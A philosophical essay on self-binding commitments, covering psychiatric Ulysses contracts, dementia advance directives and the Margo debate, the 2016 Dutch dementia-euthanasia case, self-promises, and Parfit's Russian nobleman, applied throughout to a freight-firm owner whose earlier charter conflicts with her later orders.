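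Still, many of these people knew what they were agreeing to. About a third of those who gave reasons had experienced involuntary detention, and 85% of that group supported self-binding, compared with 80% of the others. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects involuntary treatment altogether, but many of the people it wants to protect would like to be able to request it.

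### Enforcement before capacity is lost

A directive is fairly easy to defend when a patient has clearly lost capacity, because somebody has to decide for them and their own instructions are a good guide. But a directive is most useful early in an episode, when the patient may still have capacity, and doctors ordinarily have to respect a competent refusal.

Standing and Lawlor argue for enforcing the directive even then. They call the period between good health and relapse "spiralling." During this period, the patient's mood and priorities are already changing, but the patient can often still pass a test of capacity, and prompt treatment might prevent a relapse. Ulysses might have passed such a test while the Sirens were singing. He could have explained that every sailor who had tried to reach them had died, and that he could think of no better death than attempting something so extraordinary.

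Their first argument is that capacity comes in degrees. A patient can be above the usual threshold both when signing the directive and when refusing treatment, yet be much less capable the second time. Doctors could compare the two levels directly, or require a higher level of capacity to overturn a carefully considered directive. Another part of the argument is that a relapse can permanently damage what the patient finds most meaningful in life, such as relationships and principles.

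Another argument depends on the interference being temporary. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander should let him go. Similarly, doctors who can't tell whether a patient is relapsing or has really changed their mind may treat the patient until the answer is clear. Once stable, the patient is free to cancel the directive.

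Standing and Lawlor also reply to the objection that doctors do harm by forcing treatment but only allow harm when a patient relapses. They accept that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but argue that a parent who lets a baby starve is no better than one who smothers it, because the baby depends on the parent. Doctors likewise have a duty of care toward a vulnerable patient who asked for help with exactly this danger, so doing nothing could be a form of neglect.

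Standing and Lawlor imagine two versions of a patient named Jack to separate spiralling from a real change of mind. In one, Jack makes an appointment to cancel his directive and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says that he has stopped his medication, and he insists that he is fine. Standing and Lawlor think that someone who had truly reconsidered would behave like the first Jack. Whether a patient tried to cancel the directive is reasonable evidence, but people often fail to update documents. One opponent in the survey by Gergel and colleagues wrote, "I may have changed my mind about things and not updated the original plan."

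The survey also supports early enforcement less than its headline figure suggests. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost capacity. Only 12 of the 565 said they were worried about ensuring that it would not apply sooner, perhaps because most expected the loss to be obvious.

### The case against such contracts in borderline personality disorder

The opposite view is strongest for patients who rarely lose capacity. People with borderline personality disorder have intense, quickly changing emotions and often harm themselves in a crisis. In Sweden, some arrive at an emergency unit and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they would otherwise leave and act on suicidal impulses. Swedish law does not provide for this, but some psychiatrists agree to it.

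In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) oppose using the contracts for these patients. They argue that the patients can generally reason about treatment even in a crisis, and that doctors should presume they have capacity unless there is proof otherwise. They also doubt that anyone can tell which of a person's conflicting desires is authentic. A desire isn't inauthentic just because it is self-destructive, and they suspect that people who call such a desire inauthentic often dislike its consequences and want to describe their paternalism as respect for the patient.

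Their other main argument is that there is no evidence that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide, and some evidence that it does harm. Taking over a patient's decisions may prevent the patient from learning to cope with the next crisis and teach them that threatening suicide is a way to get help. Psychiatrists who detain a patient as a precaution may mainly be protecting themselves from blame. Lundahl and colleagues concede that a very short detention may not cause some of these harms.

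Lundahl and colleagues' conclusion covers only this diagnosis, and they suggest that a contract may be acceptable for manic episodes in which patients lose capacity. But they would not allow compulsory care if there is significant doubt about either the patient's incapacity or the benefit, even if the patient agreed to it beforehand. Standing and Lawlor would enforce the contract unless there is good evidence of a genuine change of mind. Their position is more plausible when early treatment has worked for the same patient before, and they would accept contracts only for treatments that the patient has already tried and found effective.

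### Values that the person still holds

Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, offers a more general test. A person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier will expresses the values she still holds when others enforce the contract better than her later will does. Under this test, the earlier will gets no special weight for coming first or for being calmer.

Lucy's case fits the test well. She presumably still values her research when she stops her medication, and a directive that keeps her off the streets serves that value better than her refusal does. But if a psychiatrist pressured the survey respondent who values being manic into signing a directive covering mania, that person's later refusal might express their values better than the directive does.

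The test has an uncomfortable result for the freight firm, because the charter becomes weaker the more thoroughly the agents reshape the owner, unless a value she acquired through their influence does not count as her own. If she still wants her drivers to share in the firm's success, and the briefings have only convinced her that the employee fund is a poor use of money, the charter may express her values better than her recent approval does, and it keeps its authority. But if the briefings have led her to stop caring whether the drivers share in the profits, the charter expresses a value that she may no longer hold.

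### What the freight-firm owner lacks

The psychiatric cases are easiest to defend when several conditions hold together, and the owner meets few of them:

| Condition | Patient with bipolar disorder | Freight-firm owner |
|---|---|---|
| A recurring state that others can recognize | Episodes with known warning signs | A gradual change with no clear beginning |
| Experience of that state | Often several earlier episodes | None, since this is her first handover |
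| An independent assessor | In Dutch law, a psychiatrist and a judge | Nobody named in the charter |
| Narrow scope | Named treatments and a time limit | Three clauses, but no end date |
| A return to health that allows review | Recovery between episodes | No break from the Monday briefings |

The owner could easily close some of these gaps by giving the charter an end date and appointing an outside accountant to judge whether a departure from it is justified. But the accountant would have trouble knowing what to look for, because the owner would easily pass any test of capacity and, unlike a psychiatric patient, has no earlier episodes to compare her behavior with.

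Two recent papers on other medical uses of Ulysses contracts suggest that this matters a great deal. Some writers have proposed such contracts to hold recipients of animal organs to infection controls. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026) rejects the idea because these patients don't expect a period of impaired judgment. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses research participants who agree to have a brain implant removed later, but then want to keep it. Their preference changes through living with the device, much as the owner's changes through living with her agents. The paper argues that this is no reason to presume that the participants have become less autonomous. If they still have capacity, the earlier agreement should not automatically override what they want now.

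The philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines a version of Homer's story that is even closer to the owner's situation. The song of his "Subtle Sirens" leaves listeners calm and rational but permanently changes their idea of how to live. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie Odysseus when he asked.

In one respect, holding the owner to her earlier wish is easier to justify than holding a psychiatric patient to theirs. Refusing her a loan doesn't require anyone to touch her, and is much milder than detaining her and injecting her with a drug. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that people can always revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, even when they are too distressed to decide autonomously. On this view, a family that commits a suicidal relative to hospital may be doing the right thing, but still infringes the relative's rights. Sun limits the argument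 to bodies and allows that consent about property can sometimes be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present.

Delaying the loan would be even easier to justify than refusing it, for the same reason that the bystander may stop the man at the bridge. But the bystander needs only a minute to find out whether the man knows about the damage, while finding out how far the briefings have shaped the owner's wish could take months.

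## Advance directives and the authority of a past self

A patient with advanced dementia will not recover, so unlike many psychiatric patients, she can never tell her doctors whether they were right to overrule her. If what she wants now conflicts with what she wrote years ago, somebody has to choose between the two.

An advance directive is a person's written instructions for their medical care, for when they can no longer decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by Agnieszka Jaworska, describes how law and medical ethics usually treat such instructions. Whoever decides for the patient follows the directive if there is one. Without a directive, they try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and they decide by her general best interests only if they know too little about her to do that. Lawyers first developed this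 approach for conditions such as permanent unconsciousness, in which the patient has no new interests that could conflict with her old ones. People with dementia can have new interests, because they may still enjoy music or gardening and grow attached to the people around them.

### Margo

While at medical school, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

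In his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. She now needs such treatment, and her doctors must decide whether to let her die even though she is plainly enjoying her life. Dworkin admitted that many people would find this troubling, but he thought the doctors should follow the directive because doing so would respect her autonomy and also be best for her.

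His conclusion depends on five claims:

- Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, whether or not they choose wisely.
- Margo has lost the general capacity to shape her life in this way, so her present wishes cannot cancel her earlier decision.
- Interests that come from a person's values matter more than interests in pleasant experiences.
- Margo can't form new interests of the weightier kind, but those she formed earlier are still hers, and other people can still serve them.
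- The woman who signed the directive and the woman who paints every day are the same person.

### Autonomy as control over a whole life

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect a decision that looks foolish. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests better than others do. On this view, Margo's directive carries little weight, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced. Her present wishes also carry little weight, because she can no longer weigh reasons.

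Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because autonomy also covers decisions people know are against their interests. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke, and a patient may give up a treatment she needs because she believes others need it more. He proposes instead that autonomy protects integrity, meaning a person's ability to lead a life that expresses her own character and convictions. Competent people have a right to use this ability as they like, even if they waste it.

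Dworkin has in mind a general capacity to see one's decisions as part of a life organized around one's own values. A person with mild dementia has this capacity if her choices are reasonably stable and fit her earlier character, but someone whose demands constantly contradict one another lacks it, however firmly she makes each one. People often use "competence" more narrowly, to mean the ability to understand a particular decision. In that sense, a patient may be unable to manage a complicated business but able to decide whether to move into a nursing home.

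Dworkin then argues for precedent autonomy, the claimed authority of a person's earlier competent decisions over their later treatment. His test case is a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions and who has signed a document refusing them even if he later asks for one. If he is dying and, with a clear mind, begs for blood because he finds he wants to live, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him when he demands blood, and he would be appalled once he recovered, Dworkin thinks they should refuse.

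The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret cannot explain the difference. Dworkin explains it by arguing that only the clear-headed man has the capacity to cancel his earlier decision, so the decision stands unless he changes his mind while still in charge of his life. Dworkin counts giving in to temptation as an exercise of autonomy, so he would not hold a competent person to a Ulysses contract. Standing and Lawlor, however, would sometimes enforce one before the patient has lost capacity.

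Dworkin accepts that his view has harsh results. If an incompetent patient pleads for treatment she once refused in writing, her right to autonomy requires the doctors to deny it. They may still have good reasons to treat her, such as common humanity, but treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limits the claim to people who made an actual decision about the circumstances they are now in. A family cannot invoke precedent autonomy by arguing that their mother was always active and would have hated this life.

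### Interests that outlast the wish

In arguing about what is best for Margo, Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things and avoiding boredom or pain. Critical interests are interests in having what one values become real, whether or not one experiences it. A parent's interest in a child's success is an example of a critical interest.

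A person's experiential interest in something ends when she would no longer enjoy it, so a woman who has outgrown her childhood love of dolls gains nothing from a doll today. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates critical interests with a sailor who cares about preserving his beautiful wooden boat. After he dies, his friends can look after the boat, and it makes sense to say they do it for his sake.

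On Dworkin's view, Margo's wish not to live with dementia expressed a critical interest. She can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so no later judgment has replaced the earlier one. That interest remains her most important one even though she no longer understands it, and the doctors serve it by letting her die.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who has criticized this position since the 1980s, objected that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that her earlier hopes went unfulfilled, but nobody can repair that now. The boat example answers this objection fairly well, because it shows that people can still serve someone's interest after that person has stopped having it. However, it does not show how much such an interest should weigh when Margo would die if her directive were followed, since preserving the boat takes nothing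 from the dead sailor.

Dresser's doubts about foresight are a stronger objection to advance directives. Dresser points out in *Advance Care Planning* that people tend to overestimate how much an illness will reduce their well-being, and that they often picture dementia through stereotypes, without understanding how patients experience it. They also have to consider too many possible treatments in advance, and they cannot revise their instructions once they lose capacity.

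Dworkin could reply that the directive expresses a value and does not depend on a forecast. This reply works well for a woman who knew she might be cheerful and still thought such a life would be degrading. It fails for a woman who signed because she expected to be miserable, since her forecast was wrong. If a directive gives the instruction without the reason, doctors cannot tell which of these women they are treating.

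According to Carter, Dresser also doubts that most people separate their critical interests from their enjoyment as neatly as Dworkin does, since many take life one day at a time. She does not reject directives altogether, but in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) she argues that others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society has a duty to protect the interests of people with disabilities, including people with dementia.

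The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* gives a reply that originated with the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden, that considering only the patient's present state means treating her as if she had never been competent, which disrespects the person she was and still is. This is a good reason to give her earlier wishes considerable weight, but it does not establish Dworkin's view that they should prevail.

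### What Margo may still be able to do

Even if Margo's past interests survive, they take priority only if she can't form new ones of the same kind. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes the assumption that dementia removes this ability. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her family but remember too little to work out how to stay in touch with them. Someone else can help her do that.

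In Jaworska's view, valuing something is more than wanting it. People who value something think they are right to do so, their self-worth depends partly on it, and they think it matters even if they will not experience the result. A patient who still cares about her family in this way has current critical interests. Jaworska thinks those interests should guide the patient's care, even if she once valued independence above everything and asked not to live with dementia.

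Carter replies on Dworkin's behalf that only some apparent values are genuine. If a man takes a hallucinogen and expresses values that clash with his character, few people would hold him to them afterwards. Dementia also alters the mind, but the comparison is imperfect because the drug wears off and the man can then disown what he said, whereas Margo will not recover and disown her contentment.

Jaworska's objection also depends on facts about the particular patient. Firlik's description shows that Margo enjoyed painting, but not that she thought it important in the sense Jaworska requires. Her doctors would have to find out whether she did.

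The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets a much lower threshold. She thinks a central point of autonomy is the exercise of will, which lets people control their experiences through their own choices. Anyone who can still choose and refuse has an ability that deserves protection, even if her choices express no deeper values. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients keep some right to make present choices because choosing gives them a "sense of liberty".

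A defender of Dworkin can answer that choices expressing a person's values have a different order of importance from mere preferences, so values should take priority when the two conflict. This answer is more convincing for a preference about lunch than for a patient's plea to stay alive. Shiffrin's argument is also weaker for Margo than for such a patient, since Margo may be content and have no wish either way about antibiotics.

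### Former desires and present dispositions

In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein reaches Dresser's practical conclusion without claiming that the patient is still autonomous. His example is Jane, who has severe dementia and lives happily in a nursing home, where she plays games with the staff and looks forward to her favorite television shows. She develops an infection that antibiotics would easily cure. Years earlier, when she was proud and fiercely independent, she signed a directive refusing all life-saving treatment, including antibiotics, if she became severely demented. As far as anyone can tell, she has lost the values behind the directive and no longer has any concept of dignity.

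Vogelstein argues that respecting people's autonomy means honoring only the desires they have now and hold competently. Jane has no such desire about antibiotics. Her autonomy therefore gives the doctors no reason either to treat her or to let her die, so they should decide based on her well-being. He would still follow the directive of an unconscious or delirious patient, because such a patient still has the desires that led her to write it.

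Honoring the wills of the dead seems to be a counterexample, but Vogelstein suggests that a will transfers conditional rights to the property when its author makes it, so the executor only gives a charity what already belongs to it. Other wishes of the dead may matter because we owe respect to the dead in general. It is wrong to desecrate a man's grave, for instance, even if he never cared what happened to it.

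The philosopher John Davis, whom Vogelstein is answering, thinks people dismiss former desires because they have the wrong cases in mind. A man who once wanted to attend every Red Sox game may now prefer to spend the time with his family. His old desire no longer counts, but only because a competent new desire conflicts with it. Jane has no new desire of that kind, so her old one may still count.

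Carter proposes asking what the patient would authentically prefer in light of her present settled dispositions. She first criticizes the ideal of integrity. Illness and family tragedy disrupt people's plans for their lives, and some plans deserve to be dropped. At 18, Carter sang in a band and felt certain that her life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but she gave up that belief when she realized the band was bad. Similarly, a white supremacist who abandons his ideology loses nothing of value, even if the change fits badly with his earlier life. A defender of Dworkin could reply that integrity only requires a life story in which one can trace such changes, but Margo's happiness would then count as the latest change in her story.

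Carter adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo cannot reflect, so Carter argues that someone must do it for her by imagining her as she is today but able to reflect. They should not consult her earlier self, who signed the directive without knowing what living with dementia would be like. Because Margo is happy every day, Carter concludes that she would endorse her present contentment and that the doctors should treat her.

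One objection is that if Margo could reflect, she might start to worry again about the shape of her life. Carter grants that this is conceivable but sets it aside, because Margo shows no sign of such worries and will never regain the ability to have them. This reply isn't entirely satisfying, because the test depends on what she would think if she could reflect, and Carter disregards one of the main things that reflection might change.

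The same test gives a different result for temporary states. An alcoholic may give his partner the key to the wine cooler and tell her not to return it, even if he asks. She has good reason to think he will disown the craving once it has passed, so she can refuse him.

Carter would keep advance directives but treat them as evidence, which a patient's later behavior can rebut. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation solely because she wanted to shorten her life with dementia. Her present happiness undermines that reason, so the doctors may overrule her. But suppose she had also written that resuscitation seldom works on frail people and that she did not want to suffer the injuries it causes. Nothing suggests that she has stopped minding pain, so the doctors should respect the refusal. Carter therefore wants people to record their reasons along with their instructions.

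In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh writes that doctors tend to favor the current preferences of a patient with dementia, while most of the philosophical literature favors the advance directive. She sides with the doctors, arguing that dementia transforms a person's outlook and that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate.

### Whether Margo is the person who signed

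All of these arguments depend on Margo being the same person as the woman who wrote the directive. Some philosophers hold that a person survives only as long as there is enough psychological continuity, such as links of memory and personality. On this view, if dementia has broken those links, the woman who wrote the directive no longer exists, and she had no more right to refuse treatment for Margo than for a stranger. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he conceded that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

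Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock tried to defend the directive's authority even if a new individual has replaced the person who wrote it. In their view, if the new individual has the mental capacities that personhood requires, nobody else may run her affairs. If she lacks them, they think the directive's writer has something like a property right over her, much as people have some say over what happens to their own corpses. This is hard to accept because Margo, unlike a corpse, is conscious and happy.

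David DeGrazia questions whether Margo would become a new individual if she lost the capacities of a person. Human beings may essentially be conscious minds of a simpler kind. If so, she could stop being a person in this demanding sense and still be the individual who signed the directive.

Jeff McMahan allows that the individual survives but asks how much the earlier and later selves should care about each other. People have a special concern for their own past and future, which philosophers call prudential concern. McMahan argues that it should weaken as the psychological links weaken, so a woman in the first stages of Alzheimer's disease should have only slight prudential concern for herself in the last stages. DeGrazia replies that she can strengthen this concern by seeing the later years as a true part of her life story. Jaworska objects that prudential concern isn't a matter of choice,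 since nobody can acquire it for a stranger by writing the stranger into their own story.

McMahan still sides with the directive, because the earlier self was rational and autonomous and lived the longer, more unified part of the life, and because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, argues that this position is inconsistent, because the same weak links that reduce the earlier woman's stake in her later life also reduce her authority over it. Ott's objection seems right, at least if that authority comes from concern for one's own future.

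Jaworska would compare what each self stands to lose. The earlier woman has a serious interest in how her life ends, but a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well. The patient's survival is at stake, so Jaworska thinks the patient's interest should usually prevail.

### The Dutch case of 2016

In the Netherlands, five official bodies had to rule on a conflict of this kind. Dutch law allows a doctor to end a patient's life on request under strict conditions, and a written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the case of a 74-year-old woman whose mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own Alzheimer's diagnosis, the woman asked in writing for euthanasia when she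 could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent." In January 2015 she changed the wording to "when I consider the time right for such," and added that euthanasia should take place at her request.

During her last year at home she often said she wanted to die, but always added "not now." After she entered a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to carry out her written request. Pans (2022) lists signs of exceptionally severe suffering, including anger, fear, frequent crying and wandering at night. However, another doctor found her cheerful when he saw her, and when the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things had not gotten that bad yet.

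The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors. She then put a sedative in the patient's coffee without telling her, though the patient's husband and daughter knew. The patient drew back when the doctor inserted the drip. She later woke and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the doctor gave the rest of the lethal drug.

| Body | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The written request was unclear, and the doctor should have stopped when the patient reacted |
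| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning |
| District Court of The Hague | The doctor acted with due care and committed no punishable offense |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | Upheld the District Court's ruling and quashed the warning |

Much of the dispute concerned the words "when I consider the time right." The review committee thought that the patient might have wanted to choose the moment herself, and that the doctor should therefore have been cautious. The District Court replied that this reading would reduce her directive to an announcement that she would ask later. It also held that the doctor did not need to check the request with a patient who could no longer understand the question, since such a duty would defeat the purpose of putting the request in writing.

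The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) ruled that doctors may interpret a written request in light of the circumstances rather than follow its literal wording. But the request must specifically cover a state of advanced dementia in which the patient can no longer express her will. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement, and two independent doctors should give their opinion beforehand. If her behavior or remarks show that her condition is not the one she described, the doctor may not proceed. According to Buijsen, the court added that objections from a patient who can no longer form a will do not automatically withdraw the request.

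Under the ruling, as in Dworkin's view, a patient who has lost capacity does not cancel her earlier decision simply by saying something different. Unlike Dworkin, the ruling also requires that she be suffering now. A woman as happy as Margo would presumably not qualify for euthanasia, whatever she had written. (In Dworkin's version she only refuses treatment, which Dutch law handles under separate rules.) The earlier wish never obliges a doctor to perform euthanasia, because Dutch patients have no right to it.

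Buijsen finds the ruling poorly reasoned. The court relied on parliamentary papers from around 2000 and did not mention fundamental rights, such as the right to life. Read literally, the phrase "no longer capable of expressing her will" would cover only patients in a deep coma, but this patient was still talking.

The Dutch regional review committees (RTE) relaxed their guidance later in 2020, as DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported. Under RTE's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to their code of practice, a doctor may treat a patient's written directive as the legally required request once she can no longer express her will.

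Doctors still rarely act on a written directive. According to Buijsen, only 14 of the 947 dementia cases doctors reported between 2012 and 2019 rested on one. Tweede Kamer (2025), a record of questions from members of the Dutch parliament, gives a figure of 6 out of 427 for 2024. The members asked why it was so low when so many people had written directives. The total number of dementia cases rose to 499 in 2025, and in 492 of them the patient was still competent to make the request. The RTE declined to speculate about why the total rose.

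### A principal above the threshold

Dworkin's argument does little to support the owner's charter against her own new orders. Margo's directive prevails because she has lost the general capacity to run her life by her own values, but the owner still has that capacity. She understands the loan, can defend it, and can explain how it fits the firm she now wants. On Dworkin's view, a competent change of mind overrides the earlier decision. Davis, who defends precedent autonomy, would presumably agree, because the owner resembles the baseball fan who now has other plans.

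Dworkin suggests that choices "radically discontinuous" with a patient's earlier values may be a sign that she has lost the capacity for autonomy. Someone might use this remark against the owner if the briefings had changed her values completely. But if a sharp break with earlier values were enough to prove incapacity, every religious convert would lose the right to decide. The identity objection doesn't affect her much either way, since she remembers writing the charter and her personality is largely the same.

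On Carter's test, the owner's steady satisfaction with how the firm is doing counts for little in favor of the loan until she has got away from the Monday briefings. Christman's original version of the test requires that people be able to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation." Carter can disregard the effects of dementia because nobody can remove them, but the owner can get away from the briefings.

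Dworkin's claim that past critical interests can still be served is more useful to the owner. When she set aside 30% of profit for her employees, she wanted them to share in the firm's success, and the fund can achieve that whether or not she still cares about it. A record of what the employees lose therefore still serves a purpose after she has changed her mind. But Margo's earlier interests keep their priority because she cannot form others to replace them. The owner can, and may already have, so her earlier concern for the drivers doesn't by itself entitle the agents to refuse her order.

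The debt limit is different from the fund, because she probably never valued a cap of twice earnings for its own sake. She wanted the firm to survive a bad year. If the supermarket contract makes a debt of four times earnings just as safe, the larger loan breaks the clause but still serves the interest behind it.

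## When the later self is competent and has changed its mind

The freight firm's owner is well above Dworkin's threshold of capacity, so on his view she can cancel her own earlier decisions. An older argument implies that the charter never bound her at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces this argument to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes, because he can repeal any that trouble him and "he is free, that can be free when he will." The owner wrote the charter and can rewrite it at any time, so it seems to restrict her only as long as she wants it to.

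### The release puzzle

In the late 1950s the philosopher Marcus Singer turned Hobbes's remark into a general argument. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right, and can release the first person from the duty by giving up that right. But nobody can release himself from a duty, so nobody can owe anything to himself. Singer concluded that people who say "I promised myself" are only expressing determination. Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, describes a further doubt that promises to oneself would matter much even if they were possible.

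Many philosophers influenced by Kant reply that some duties to oneself cannot be waived, because they rest on lasting facts about a person, such as the capacity for free choice. They may be right about self-respect, but a debt limit of twice annual earnings hardly rests on a fact of that kind.

Paul Schofield instead divides the person into earlier and later selves. A young smoker may owe it to his older self to stop, and he can't waive that duty now because he doesn't yet see things from the older man's point of view. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, objects that this would rule out sensible trade-offs, such as having a painful operation next month to avoid more pain in later years. In the charter case, the owner would have to owe the duty to her earlier self, who wrote the charter eighteen months ago. That earlier self can no longer release her, so the owner could never escape the debt limit,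 even if the supermarket contract made it pointless.

A more promising reply is that the duty is not empty even though people can release themselves from it. Rosati argues that a promise binds until release, however easy release would be. Suppose a man has promised a friend a ride from the airport and knows that she would release him if he phoned. If he neither phones nor picks her up, he has broken his promise.

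This reply works only if releasing oneself takes more than doing the forbidden thing. Daniel Muñoz thinks it usually doesn't, since someone who chooses to act against his own right thereby waives it. Others set conditions. Yuliya Kanygina, whose view Schaab discusses, requires that the release reflect the person's considered commitments. By that standard, a leading scientist who injects himself with an experimental drug after weighing the risk against a possible breakthrough has released himself from a duty not to harm himself, but a medical student who does so out of bravado has not. New information can also justify a release, as when someone who promised himself he would save for a laptop gets a raise and can afford it at once.

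On this view, the charter binds the owner until she properly releases herself, and signing at the end of a Monday briefing may not be enough to do that. People who give up a right against somebody else have to be informed and free to refuse, and there seems to be no reason to lower the standard when they give up a protection against themselves. If she goes through the figures with an outsider and still wants the loan, the clause no longer binds her. The reply therefore supports delaying her order but not refusing it permanently.

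### Giving someone else the power of release

The owner could have avoided the puzzle by making her promise to someone else. If she had promised the employees 30% of the profit, only they could have released her from it. If a loan agreement had barred the firm from borrowing more than twice its earnings, only the bank could have waived that limit.

The difficulty returns when the other person, like the drunk man's friends, has merely promised to hold her to her own wishes. In most of the cases that Schelling finds easy, the later self is temporarily half asleep, exhilarated, furious, terrified or unable to put down a puzzle. The owner is none of these. According to a review in Partisan Review (1984), Schelling also observed that the law generally withholds this kind of help. A man can't, for example, have himself held on a "fat farm" against his later will.

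### Parfit's Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a case in which the later self is thinking clearly and the helper still has a reason to refuse him. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise that she will refuse. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of her husband as a later self and not as the man who asked for the promise. Years later he does lose them, asks for her consent to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

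Parfit says most people believe that anyone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him, whatever its content. If so, adding "even if I change my mind" doesn't help, because he can waive that part too. Someone who has been promised that he will never be given cigarettes, even if he begs, can't waive the promise by begging, but only because addiction clouds his judgment. The Russian's judgment is clear, so his wife can think herself still bound only if he is, in some sense, not the person to whom she made the promise.

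Parfit thinks there is such a sense. In his view, a person's survival depends on psychological links, which can be strong or weak. Nations survive in a similar way, and historians separate Anglo-Saxon from medieval England where the links weaken. The wife may likewise divide her husband's life in two. She made her promise to the young man she loved, and he no longer exists to release her from it, much as a man who has died cannot release her from a promise to help his children.

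His conclusion is cautious. The theory of identity makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but it doesn't prove that she is right to refuse.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds the case much more complicated than it looks. If the older man is too different to release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land, since Parfit holds that people can bind only themselves by a promise. Some twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps she is no longer bound by the younger woman's promise. She may not even be his wife, because marriage vows end when a spouse dies, and Parfit compares the loss of the young man to a death. Beck adds that someone who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to all of him, so what remains of the young man may have some right to release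 her.

The objection about the land is the most serious, but it depends on the young man not yet owning it. If he had already inherited, he could have given it to the peasants immediately, and his later self would have had nothing to revoke. The freight firm's owner already had her company, so she could have transferred part of it to her employees when she wrote the charter. Instead she kept the whole firm and left instructions about future profits, though she might change her mind before the firm made them.

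There is another way to test the case. Parfit (1971) remarks in a footnote that the nature and cause of such a change would make a difference, but he does not pursue the point. Suppose the nobleman loses his ideals to exactly the same degree in four versions of the story:

| What changed his mind | What the young man would have thought of it | A reasonable response from his wife |
|---|---|---|
| Age: he grows cautious and fond of comfort | This is what he feared | Hard to say, since he asked her to resist this change but is now thinking clearly |
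| Argument: a critic shows him that moneylenders would soon own the peasants' plots | He wanted the peasants to be better off, so he would want to know | Consent, and help him find a better plan |
| A flatterer: a guest tells him every evening that great families are born to own land | He would be embarrassed | Ask him again once the guest has left |
| A hired adviser: his steward, who earns a share of the rents, shows him only accounts of failed peasant farms | He would feel cheated | Get accounts from someone else, then ask him again |

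If only the amount of change mattered, the wife should respond the same way in all four versions. That seems wrong, so the idea of successive selves can't be the whole explanation. The idea adds the most to other explanations in the version about age, which is also the version where many people would side with the older man.

Both the guest and the steward distort the nobleman's judgment, but the steward is more troubling. The guest may get bored and go home. The steward earns more if the nobleman keeps the land, so he has a reason to continue for years and to select facts that favor keeping it. If the wife consents at once, the steward has in effect decided what happens to the estate. But peasant farms may really be failing, so she should check the accounts before she decides.

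### One person with a plan

Treating a person's earlier and later selves as separate people in order to give earlier decisions some weight would also unsettle marriages and most other long commitments. The philosophers Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen both explain why a plan can matter even to someone who has remained the same person throughout.

Bratman argues that people make partial plans and fill in the details as they go because they have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Plans serve these purposes only if they are fairly stable, so people should not reopen them whenever an alternative looks attractive. When they should reopen a plan depends on which habits of reconsidering serve them well in the long run. At the freight firm, the bank and the drivers have made their own arrangements on the assumption that debt will stay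 low. The owner set the limit for events like the sale of a competitor's trucks, so that sale is a poor reason to reopen the question, and a ten-year supermarket contract is a much better one.

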